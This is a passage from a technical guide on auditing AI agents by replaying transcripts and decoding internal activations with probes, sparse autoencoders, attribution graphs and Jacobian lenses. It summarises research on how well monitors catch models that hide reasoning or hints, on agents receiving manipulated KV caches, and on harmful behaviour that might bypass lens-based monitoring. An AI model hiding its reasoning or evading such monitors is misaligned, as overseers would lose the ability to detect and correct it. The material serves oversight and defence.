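| Save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact token ids for every call | The tokenizer splits the text differently |
| Hidden system messages, filled-in template and tool list | Everything after the first difference changes |
| Tool outputs, retrieved documents and memory, as the model received them | A live source returns something new |
| Images and audio, with the settings used to process them | The token ids contain only placeholders |
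| The weights and any adapters (small sets of add-on weights) | The replay uses a different model or is impossible |
| Precision of the weights, activations and KV cache | Rounding looks like a fault, or hides one |
| Server version, kernels, and type and number of GPUs | Drift is larger and harder to explain |
| Batch size and padded width, if the server used BlockLock | The guarantee of an exact match no longer applies |
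| Expert routing, for mixture-of-experts models | Different weights process some tokens |
| Seed, sampling method and settings | The investigator can't run the token check, except with greedy decoding |
| Log-probabilities and fingerprints | There is nothing to compare the replay with |

The seed isn't necessary for recovering activations, since the transcript already contains the tokens that the server picked.

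With these records, a replay might go as follows:

1. Check the hash of the weights, and load them with the original software and precision.
2. Feed in the saved token ids and other inputs directly, without converting any text back into tokens or calling any tools.
3. Compare the log-probabilities and fingerprints with the saved ones at every position.
4. Repeat the replay unchanged, to see how much the results vary on their own.
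5. Replay some ordinary sessions from the same day and server, to learn how much drift is normal.
6. Read the activations only if the session's drift is within that range.

The fourth step is easy to forget. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text by itself twice before running it in a batch, and the selected tokens always matched between the two runs. Without this control, they couldn't have attributed the later changes to batching.

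When a replay doesn't match, the position of the first large difference helps identify the cause. Each token can affect only its own position and later ones, so an error at position 5,000 doesn't change the first 4,999. If the fingerprints match up to some position and differ from there on, the investigator should look for a wrong token or tool output at that point. Large differences from the beginning suggest the wrong weights, precision or template. Small, scattered differences probably come from rounding.

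Subtle faults can remain even when a result matches within the normal range. Chen deliberately introduced five kinds of error, such as rounding twice, into the last steps of an 8-bit kernel. Each moved a result by at most one step of the number format, as legitimate rounding can, and a set of checks that allowed a one-step difference missed four of the five. Errors this small rarely matter for reading a representation, but they could change the outcome of a near-tie like the one between "pay" and "hold".

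## Cases where a saved transcript is not enough

Replay recovers a model's internal state only if the saved tokens and weights fully determine it. If the system carries over information from text that nobody saved, the transcript has missing history and replay produces the wrong state. A transcript can also have missing checkpoints, which means the model did so much between one written token and the next that the transcript doesn't show how it reached its answer. The investigator can still recompute the state in this case, and better decoding tools can help interpret it, but those tools can't recover missing history.

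| Design | What is missing | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in continuous vectors | Checkpoints | Small research models |
| Repeated loops through the same layers | Checkpoints | Open models such as Nanbeige4.2-3B and Ouro; reportedly GPT-6 Astra |
| History compressed into a fixed-size state | History, if the service keeps the state but not the text | Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron 3 Super |
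| Weights that change during use | History, if the changes outlast the saved text | Research designs |
| Agents that exchange caches or vectors | Checkpoints, and history if nobody saved the sender's session | Research systems |
| Context that the service summarises or edits | History, in the customer's own log | OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs |

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Models trained with the Coconut or CODI method do part of their reasoning without producing tokens. They feed the final-layer vector back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps, then return to writing text.

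Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained such models from GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, with six of these silent steps. One test question was about Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and has solved 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A transcript would contain the question and the answer, 70. The researchers used the model's output matrix to list the ten tokens closest to each vector:

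| Vector | Numbers among its top ten tokens | Matching step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | |
| 2 | 30, in first place | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| 4 | 5, 8 | |
| 5 | 40, in first place | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| 6 | 30 | |
| 7 | 70, in first place | 30 + 40 = 70 |

This session has missing checkpoints but no missing history, since anyone with the question and the weights can compute the vectors again.

The vectors are still worth saving. In an ordinary replay, each saved token stops small rounding differences from changing the next input, but nothing stops them when the model feeds vectors back in instead of tokens. Six vectors from Llama 3.2 1B take only 24 KB (6 × 2,048 × 2 bytes), and an investigator can feed the saved vectors back in as if they were tokens.

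The Carmen example is fairly typical of correct answers. Across the four models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete valid solution in the vectors for 65–93% of correctly answered arithmetic questions and 24–36% of wrongly answered ones. They found solutions to unrelated questions only 2–8% of the time. In these tests, the search could also take numbers from the question. When it couldn't, the rates for three of the models fell to 8–17%, because their vectors mostly contained results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

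That search works only if the auditor already knows the solution. A second method guesses a step and tests it by changing the question. If Carmen takes 11 minutes per crossword instead of 10, the step that gave 30 should now give 33. For the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, this method found a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such changes had to give the expected result, and for 67% when all three did. The Llama version scored up to 49 percentage points lower.

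Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors are readable at all. The vectors are also harder to decode on longer problems. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that on some long chains of calculations, usually only CODI's last intermediate result could be decoded, and occasionally the last two. A developer can build in checkpoints during training, as in SIM-CoT, which trains an extra decoder to match each silent step to a written one (*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, 2026).

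An auditor should also check that the silent steps affect the model's answers. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed all these steps, the models gave almost the same answers on two sets of logic puzzles.

### Models that loop

A looped model runs each token through the same layers several times. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, Nanbeige4.2-3B uses its 22 layers twice and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking uses its 48 layers four times. The transcript can still be replayed, but the log needs extra fields. Some designs vary the number of loops from token to token, so the server should record the count for each token. Huginn starts its loops from random numbers, so an exact replay also needs the random seed.

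Losing the seed probably has little effect on Huginn's answers, because its developers trained it to reach the same token from any starting point. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added noise fifty times as large as the starting state to models of this type, which were largely unaffected. The early loops of a rerun would still differ from the original ones, which may be the loops an auditor wants to read.

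Using the wrong precision is riskier, because each loop reuses the same rounded weights. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of rounding Huginn's weights on its output over 32 loops. With 4-bit weights, the effect of rounding in all the loops together was 4.09 times the sum of the effects of rounding in one loop at a time. With 8-bit weights, it was 1.65 times the sum.

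Saving the cache takes a lot of storage because every loop has its own keys and values. Ouro-1.4B needs 768 KB per token, six times as much as the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier storage table. Saving one vector from each of its four loops takes only 16 KB per token.

The best place to take that vector depends on the model. Applying the ordinary output matrix at the end of a loop can show which token the model would write if it stopped there. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of eight models, 76–89% of answer tokens were already final after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% were final by then, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 loops to reach 90%.

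An unstated intermediate idea, like the spider in the web question, may not appear in the saved vectors. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) looked for such ideas with a tool that estimates how a vector will affect later output. In Huginn, they became readable by the second or third loop and stayed readable through all 16. Ouro erased them at the end of each loop and recomputed them in the next, so vectors saved only at the loop boundaries would not show them. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that the readability of Huginn's states varied sharply with the layer and the decoding method.

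Looping can also make the written reasoning less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* scored how well Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's reasoning revealed a planted hint that the model had been told to hide. On logic questions, the score fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. But the score changed little on five of the eight tasks, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

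OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most prominent deployed model that may use looping. The Information reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of the model, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Pachocki also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but points out that twice as many ordinary layers would also fit this statement. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

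### History in a fixed-size state

In some layers, hybrid models replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary called a recurrent state, which each new token updates. Fu and colleagues, who study what such states reveal about users, point out that a cache entry belongs to one token, while a number in the recurrent state mixes contributions from many. An auditor therefore can't look up the part of the state that came from a particular message.

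If the service starts each request with an empty state and logs every token, there is no missing history. But it can also keep the state and drop the text. Suppose the Kestrel user states the rule about approved invoices on Monday. On Tuesday the service continues from the saved state, but it has deleted Monday's text. In this simplified version, the state is a single number and each message contributes a value x:

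```
new state = 0.5 × old state + x
```

| | Original run | Replay of Tuesday's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| After Monday's rule (x = 4) | 4 | No record, so 0 |
| After Tuesday's first message (x = 1) | 3 | 1 |
| After Tuesday's second message (x = 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If the agent pays whenever the state is above 2, it pays the invoice in the original run but holds it in the replay. Tuesday's transcript is exact, so replaying it more carefully won't help. The investigator can't work backwards from the final state either, because the state would have ended at the same 2.5 if there had been no rule on Monday and Tuesday's messages had been worth 3 and 1.

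Learned rules determine what real models keep, so old information can fade or last. Fu and colleagues could still infer private facts and response rules from the state after the conversation had moved on to other subjects. They also swapped the recurrent states of two conversations while leaving the attention cache alone, which changed how strongly the model favoured one answer over another.

Besides the transcript, the log keeps a copy of the model's recurrent state at the start of each request, with a hash of the tokens that produced it. The copy stays the same size however long the history is. Auditors can use it to reproduce the model's behaviour even after someone deletes the earlier text, though it may expose private information from that text.

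### Weights that change during use

Some designs go further and update part of the model while it works. Park and colleagues name three: fast weights, test-time training and Titans. In test-time training, the model takes a small training step on the text it is reading:

```
new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on this text
```

Unlike in-context learning, this changes the weights themselves. The model file on disk stays the same, so its checksum would still match.

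If changes to the model's weights end with the session, a replay can reproduce them, provided the log records every token, the step size and how the software divided the text into chunks. If the changes carry over to the next session, the operator also needs a snapshot of the changing weights at the start of each session, along with any running averages the training method uses. There is little public evidence that large commercial services do this.

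### Agents that pass on caches

Agents usually send each other text. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system, LatentMAS, in which one agent instead passes its whole KV cache to the next. The second agent continues as if it had done the first one's work itself, and there is no message between them to read.

An operator that saved both sessions can rebuild the cache by replaying the first agent and passing the result to the second. For each handover, the log should identify the sender's session and include a hash of the cache. It should also list the positions sent, because some systems keep only 10–20% of them to save bandwidth. If the first agent belongs to another company that won't share its log, the operator can't rebuild the cache and needs to have saved a copy.

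The hash can also reveal tampering. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies attacks in which one agent supplies a manipulated cache. Replaying unaltered transcripts would produce an unmanipulated cache, so without a hash of the cache the agent received, the investigator might never notice the manipulation. *KVMARK* proposes detecting tampering with a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that breaks when someone alters the cache.

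If the cache is gone, an investigator can still estimate whether it mattered. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) gives the receiving agent a cache from a different example, which separates the benefit of having any cache from that of having the right one. If swapping caches on similar tasks rarely changes the agent's actions, the missing cache is less likely to explain the incident.

### Context that the service edits

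Most companies are far more likely to run into this problem than any of the others. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that removes old tool results on the server before the prompt reaches Claude. By default, it starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The customer's copy of the conversation doesn't change, so it still includes the results that were removed from the prompt.

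Suppose the Kestrel agent looks up 11 records, and the first contains a warning that the supplier's bank details changed last week. By the time the agent pays, the server has replaced the first eight results in the agent's prompt with placeholders. An investigator would see the warning in the customer's log and wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it.

The missing record here is one small field in each response, `applied_edits`, which would show eight cleared tool uses. The server clears the oldest results first, so an investigator with this count and the settings can usually work out which results remained.

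Compaction, which replaces old messages with a shorter version, is harder to reconstruct. OpenAI's server can compact the conversation in the middle of a response, at a threshold the customer sets, and return an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one form of compaction keeps user messages word for word and puts everything else into the encrypted item. An auditor could then still read the Kestrel rule but not the warning about the bank details.

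OpenAI tells developers that they can drop anything before the latest compaction item from later requests. Developers should still log the dropped material, along with the encrypted item and the point at which it appeared. Even then, they would know what went into the compaction but would need OpenAI's help to read what it produced.

Asking the model is a partial substitute. In one of OpenAI's code examples, a developer compacts a request to plan a trip to Kyoto, sends the compacted item back and asks which city the trip is to. An investigator could similarly ask whether Kestrel's bank details had changed. A correct answer would show that the information survived, but a wrong one could be the model's mistake. Sending the item back can also change the session. OpenAI warns that on models from 6.2 onwards, a compaction made with custom instructions can cause the server to drop later reasoning.

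Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a similar service, in which Claude writes a summary on the server. Anthropic also offers a version that runs in the customer's software and can shrink a conversation from about 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. The customer can save both the summary and the original. If a tool command has not yet returned a result, this version deletes the command before summarising, and Claude issues it again if necessary. A log may therefore contain the same command twice.

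### The save-and-restore test

An operator can follow all this advice and still miss a hidden store. The test that Park and colleagues propose, which also works for checking a recording format, is designed to expose one. It rests on a condition they call history sufficiency:

```
If S(H) = S(H′), then for every continuation c,
behaviour after H and c has the same distribution as behaviour after H′ and c.
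```

The declared state S(H) is everything the operator says the system has kept from a history H. If the declared state is complete, two sessions with different histories H and H′ but the same declared state must behave alike from then on.

To test the Kestrel agent, the operator could state the rule about approved invoices, restore the declared state in a fresh process, and ask both copies to pay the same invoice. The operator should compare the copies' next states and the scores they give each possible token before choosing one, since a hidden influence may shift the scores without changing the chosen token. If the original gives "pay" a probability of 90% and the restored copy gives it 20%, something outside the declared state was affecting the original, perhaps an undeclared cache that still holds the rule.

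In a variation that tests deletion, the operator states the rule in one session, deletes it, and compares that session with another that never contained it. If the saved states are identical but only the agent in the first session pays, the rule remains somewhere outside those states.

The fresh process must not have access to the original's remote storage, or both copies could read the same hidden cache and agree. A cache that only saves computing time will correctly pass, because it doesn't change the output. When the test fails, the operator can look for the cause by clearing one store at a time. A pass is good evidence only for the requests the tester tried, since a question about the weather wouldn't reveal a hidden rule about invoices. The tester should repeat the restoration to see how much rounding alone changes the scores.

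There is little evidence so far that restoring a saved state works. Park and colleagues saved and reloaded 44 records built from real conversations, and the visible entries in all 44 looked the same afterwards. But they did not check the system's later behaviour, and the saved state left out details such as where each entry came from. With a closed service, the provider would have to run the test, because a customer can't start a copy that is cut off from the provider's other storage.

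## Reading a captured state with probes, feature dictionaries and token lenses

The sample record includes a vector of 4,096 numbers from the token before the Kestrel payment, and none of those numbers means much by itself. To read the vector, an auditor measures how far it points along directions that already have a meaning. A linear probe gets its direction from labelled examples. A feature dictionary finds thousands of directions in a large collection of activations, and a token lens takes its directions from the model's vocabulary. These methods work best on concepts that appeared many times in the model's training data, which the Kestrel rule did not.

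### Linear probes

A linear probe answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Its developer runs texts with known answers through the model and saves the activations x_j from one layer. Training then finds a vector w and a number b that separate the two groups as well as possible:

```
score = average of w · x_j over all tokens j
p     = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score + b)))
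raise an alarm if p > threshold
```

For example, suppose that activations have two numbers, w = (2, −1), b = −1 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Token | Activation | w · x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 3 |

The average is 1.33, which gives p = 0.58 and triggers an alarm. If seven harmless tokens follow, each scoring −1, the average drops to −0.3 and p to 0.21, so the alarm disappears even though the suspicious tokens are still there.

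This kind of dilution is one reason probes can fail on long prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that existing designs did badly when moved from short prompts to long ones. One of their solutions uses the score of the highest-scoring token instead of the average. In the example, that score stays at 3 however much harmless text follows.

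Probes cost little to run because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at classifying the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error rate was lower than with either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes in the Gemini models that the public uses. The researchers warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

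Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot sessions. At that setting, the probe resisted attacks almost as well as separate classifier models did. It tended to make different mistakes from theirs, which makes it useful in combination with them.

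A probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily sessions. If ten of those sessions were real attacks and the probe caught all ten, 99% of its alarms would be false. The probe would be accurate enough for deciding which sessions to save or review, but a single alarm would be weak evidence that the session was an attack.

Probes read some properties much more accurately than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-1.7B distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 87.4% balanced accuracy, and worked best at the last layer. Probes for whether an answer was correct worked best in the middle layers, but on questions from before the model's training cutoff, they lost most of their advantage when compared with a baseline that used only features of the prompt.

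The sample record for the Kestrel chat contains a low score from a "deception" probe. The score may well be accurate, since the agent wasn't deceiving anyone, but nobody had trained a probe to detect that a user had changed what counts as approved.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called features, without labelled examples. It has to rebuild each activation h from as few features as possible:

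```
f    = max(0, W_e h + b_e)       strength of each feature, mostly zero
ĥ    = W_d f + b_d               reconstruction
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |f_i|
```

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them. Some versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using the second penalty. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "invoices" or "uncertainty".

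A feature dictionary turns one vector into a list of active features and their strengths. The list can include concepts that nobody thought to look for or that have no one-word name. The main drawback is training, since each dictionary covers one place in one model and may need billions of activations, as Goodfire's did.

A concept that a user invents in one prompt will probably not have its own feature. Suppose activations have three numbers, and the dictionary has a "supplier" feature that points along the first and an "approval" feature that points along the second. In the Kestrel chat, the rule adds 1.5 along the third:

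```
activation      = (2, 1, 1.5)
reconstruction  = (2, 1, 0)
squared error   = 1.5² = 2.25
```

(The penalty on feature strengths would also shrink the 2 and the 1 slightly.) A feature for the third direction would remove this error. But training adjusts the dictionary to lower the average loss over billions of activations, and the Kestrel rule occurred in one chat, probably after training. The auditor would see "supplier" and "approval" in the feature list, but the rule would be in the unlabelled error. An unusually large error might be a sign of something new, but ordinary activations also leave errors.

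### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't tell an auditor which ones influenced the output. An attribution graph estimates this for one output token:

1. Researchers replace each MLP in the model with a feature dictionary trained to reproduce its output.
2. They run the prompt and hold the attention shares and scaling factors fixed at their values from that run. The influence of one feature on the next is then a simple multiplication.
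3. Starting from the output token, they calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to its score.
4. They repeat this for the largest contributors until they reach the tokens of the prompt, and discard the weak links.

In the Kestrel case, the graph might start from the difference between the scores for "pay" and "hold". The numbers here are invented.

| Source | Strength | Effect per unit | Contribution |
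|---|---|---|---|
| "Approval" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Invoice" feature | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Caution" feature | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Error the features don't explain | – | – | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **1.6** |

The auditor would then ask what activated the "approval" feature. If most of its activation came from the user's message and little from the supplier's database entry, that would be a strong lead. This tracing would also work without a feature for the Kestrel rule, because the graph ends at the words of the prompt.

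*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, recounts how Anthropic researchers used this method in 2025 to trace multi-step reasoning and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But each graph covers only one token, and a payment command contains many. Because the attention shares are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to the user's message. The graph also describes the replacement model, so the auditor should check an important link by changing the linked feature in the original model.

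### The logit lens

A token lens describes an activation as a ranked list of words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix W_U to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

```
logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))
```

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the final matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens needs no training and works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may store the same concept along a different direction. Suppose the final matrix reads "spider" from the first number of a vector and "been" from the second, but an earlier layer stores "spider" in the second number. The lens would then misread that layer's vector (0.2, 2) as "been".

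*J-Space* gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gave words such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers it examined. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The logit lens also fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT, according to earlier research cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026).

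The tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a translation from each layer to the model's final output. Because it is trained to predict that output, it tends to show the answer to a multi-step question rather than the intermediate steps. An auditor looking for the step "spider" might therefore see only the answer "eight".

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations*. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes at that point or later. A Jacobian is a matrix that contains these effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. The J-lens averages it over many texts:

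```
J_L       = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_L,t
            over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t
J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_L · h))
```

Here h_L,t is the residual stream at layer L and position t. In the two-number example, J_L would swap the numbers, because the later layers do. The vector (0.2, 2) would become (2, 0.2), so the lens would correctly give "spider".

Averaging matters because the effect of a change depends on the text around it. A representation of spiders may lead to the word "eight" in one prompt and "web" in another. The average keeps the effect common to most contexts, which is to make the model more likely to say "spider". On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, well before the word appeared in the logit lens.

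Anthropic fitted its lens on 1,000 prompts that resembled the model's training text. Each prompt takes one forward pass and one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream, so an 8-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 would need about 4.1 million backward passes for 1,000 prompts. However, Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work, points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that ten prompts worked almost as well in Anthropic's own tests. Nanda's team fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 GPUs.

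The finished matrices for the 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 1 GB. Reading a vector then requires one matrix multiplication, followed by applying the final word matrix. Auditors of open models may not need to fit their own lenses, because Neuronpedia hosts ready-made ones and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides files for several models with up to 122 billion parameters.

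The lens works best in a band of middle-to-late layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) puts Anthropic's band at 38–92% of the model's depth, or roughly layers 12 to 29 of a 32-layer model. The sample record stops at layer 20, and Gemma's "spider" was clearest at 65–71% of that model's depth, so an operator who plans to use this lens should also save layers such as 24 and 28. At 20 actions per session, the two extra layers would add only about 0.3 MB.

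### Testing the readout with swaps

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, so researchers can edit an activation as well as read it. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each direction the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. If the amounts are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", and the rest of the vector is 2, then (3, 0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 3, 2).

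Anthropic's researchers tested whether the spider swap worked only because the "spider" direction partly contained "8", so that exchanging it for "ant" inserted some "6". They also swapped the answers directly, and found that swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model identified the animal first.

A swap can also change words that come before the one it targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and the J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light".

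Other swaps were less reliable. The researchers replaced countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, for example exchanging France for China in questions about capitals and languages. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. If an auditor swaps a weakly present concept and nothing changes, that is poor evidence that the concept didn't matter.

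J-space is Anthropic's name for the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can account for. It makes up at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. Anthropic tested this with concept vectors built without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same unstated word. Swapping only the J-space part of these vectors changed the answer to a two-step question 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed it 28% of the time, but only 6% when Anthropic held the J-space part fixed.

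The other nine-tenths still matters to an auditor. In one test, Claude had to continue a passage whose lines were a certain width. It broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Claude was asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had used the width both times, so an empty readout doesn't show that the model lacked the information.

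### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. Some readouts make no sense even to the researchers who designed the lens. These researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, and they don't consider monitoring the J-space enough to catch every dangerous plan.

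The concepts a lens can name also depend on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the joke, but after the researchers subtracted the directions for these tokens, it explained the nutritional benefits of eggs. They chose this example by hand and describe the finding as preliminary. An auditor who searched only for English words would have missed these tokens.

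J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Anthropic's researchers didn't know whether those layers lacked readable content or the lens failed to read it. *R-lens* (2026) shows that the J-lens misses at least some readable content there. The R-lens changes how the calculation passes backwards through the layers, so that errors build up less. For a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested. Most of the concepts it finds early appear in the J-lens at later layers, so it is most useful for following a computation from layer to layer.

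Other proposals change what goes into the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) keeps only the pairs of positions where the Jacobian is largest. The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues used to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, gives less weight to groups of activations that produce incoherent readouts. They found that the ordinary J-lens ranked the same unrelated words highly at many layers, so an auditor should also apply the lens to some ordinary sessions and distrust any word that appears in all of their readouts.

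### Independent tests

Nanda's team repeated Anthropic's experiments with Qwen 3.6 27B and got mixed results. They confirmed several findings, including that the model used English words internally for prompts in other languages. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. In the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

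Nanda still finds the central claim convincing and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses about why a model did something than for confirming them. One reader of the review tested whether the lens could detect hidden influence from hints, using Qwen2.5-7B. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

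*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on Minerva-7B. In the middle band of layers, the J-lens found 25 prompts where the model seemed to represent an answer it was suppressing. The logit lens found 21 of these and no others. The J-lens's advantage is small, so an investigator in a hurry could reasonably start with the logit lens.

The most negative result comes from *J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting the next few tokens, which is harder to dismiss because the J-lens is supposed to capture words the model may say later. However, the test didn't look for unstated intermediate words, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. I would treat this as a reason to check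 the J-lens on any small model before using it, not as evidence against the results on Claude.

The post also shows that scores can be misleading. A version of the lens with 99% of its entries removed scored better than the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses for 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic filler such as commas. Common tokens are often a good guess, so the score improved even though the lens was no longer extracting information from the model's internal state.

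### Meanings that exist in only one context

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What the auditor gets | Can it detect a meaning that exists only in this context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of one concept | One score | Only if the auditor suspects it and trains a new probe |
| Sparse autoencoder | Up to billions of activations | A list of active features | Only as a mixture of existing features, or as unexplained error |
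| Attribution graph | Feature dictionaries for many layers | Links from the prompt to one output token | It can find the words that introduced the meaning, without naming it |
| Logit lens | Nothing | A ranked list of words, best in late layers | Only if an existing word fits |
| Jacobian lens | A few prompts of ordinary text | A ranked list of words, best in middle to late layers | Only if an existing word fits |

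The Kestrel rule combines familiar concepts in a new way, which is the easier case. A J-lens reading just before the payment might well show "approved", but the lens lists words without the relationships between them. If the user had approved Kestrel's invoices and rejected another supplier's, the list might contain both suppliers, "approved" and "rejected". It would look much the same if the user had rejected Kestrel's invoices and approved the other supplier's.

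An auditor could learn more by replaying the session twice, once with the user's rule and once with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place. Any word or feature that differed sharply between the two replays before the payment would be a candidate, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess it in advance. Swapping "approved" for "pending" would then test whether the candidate affected the payment. I don't know of a published test on a business rule like this one.

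The closest evidence, on false statements, comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which uses the J-lens to count words related to falsity while a model writes its answer. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when the system prompt was empty. The version that the researchers had trained to accept facts from the prompt showed no such increase. The lens can therefore help show how a model treats a claim that exists only in the prompt, although here the researchers knew which words to count.

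Completely new meanings are harder to detect with the J-lens because of the same averaging that makes its output readable. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) models the strength of a concept in the lens partly by how consistent its effect is across contexts. A direction that gets its meaning from a single conversation has no such consistency, so the lens should mostly miss it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explores versions that handle longer phrases, which would help with "prompt injection" but not with a concept that has no name.

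In the word-grid experiments, for example, "apple" took a position next to "bird", but no probe, feature or token stood for that position. The researchers found the grid by comparing the vectors of different words within the same context, which needs no dictionary. An auditor can do this with any capture that includes enough occurrences of the relevant words. If the vectors for "Kestrel" moved towards those for suppliers the company had already approved, that would suggest the model had begun to treat them alike, even if no lens or dictionary could label the change.

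## Translating a captured state into sentences

A token lens gives an auditor separate words, such as "approved" and "Kestrel". A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations, can write a sentence that explains how those words relate. However, it can also write an equally fluent sentence about a supplier that was never mentioned in the session.

The two main kinds of verbalizer are activation oracles, which answer a question about an activation, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced NLAs.

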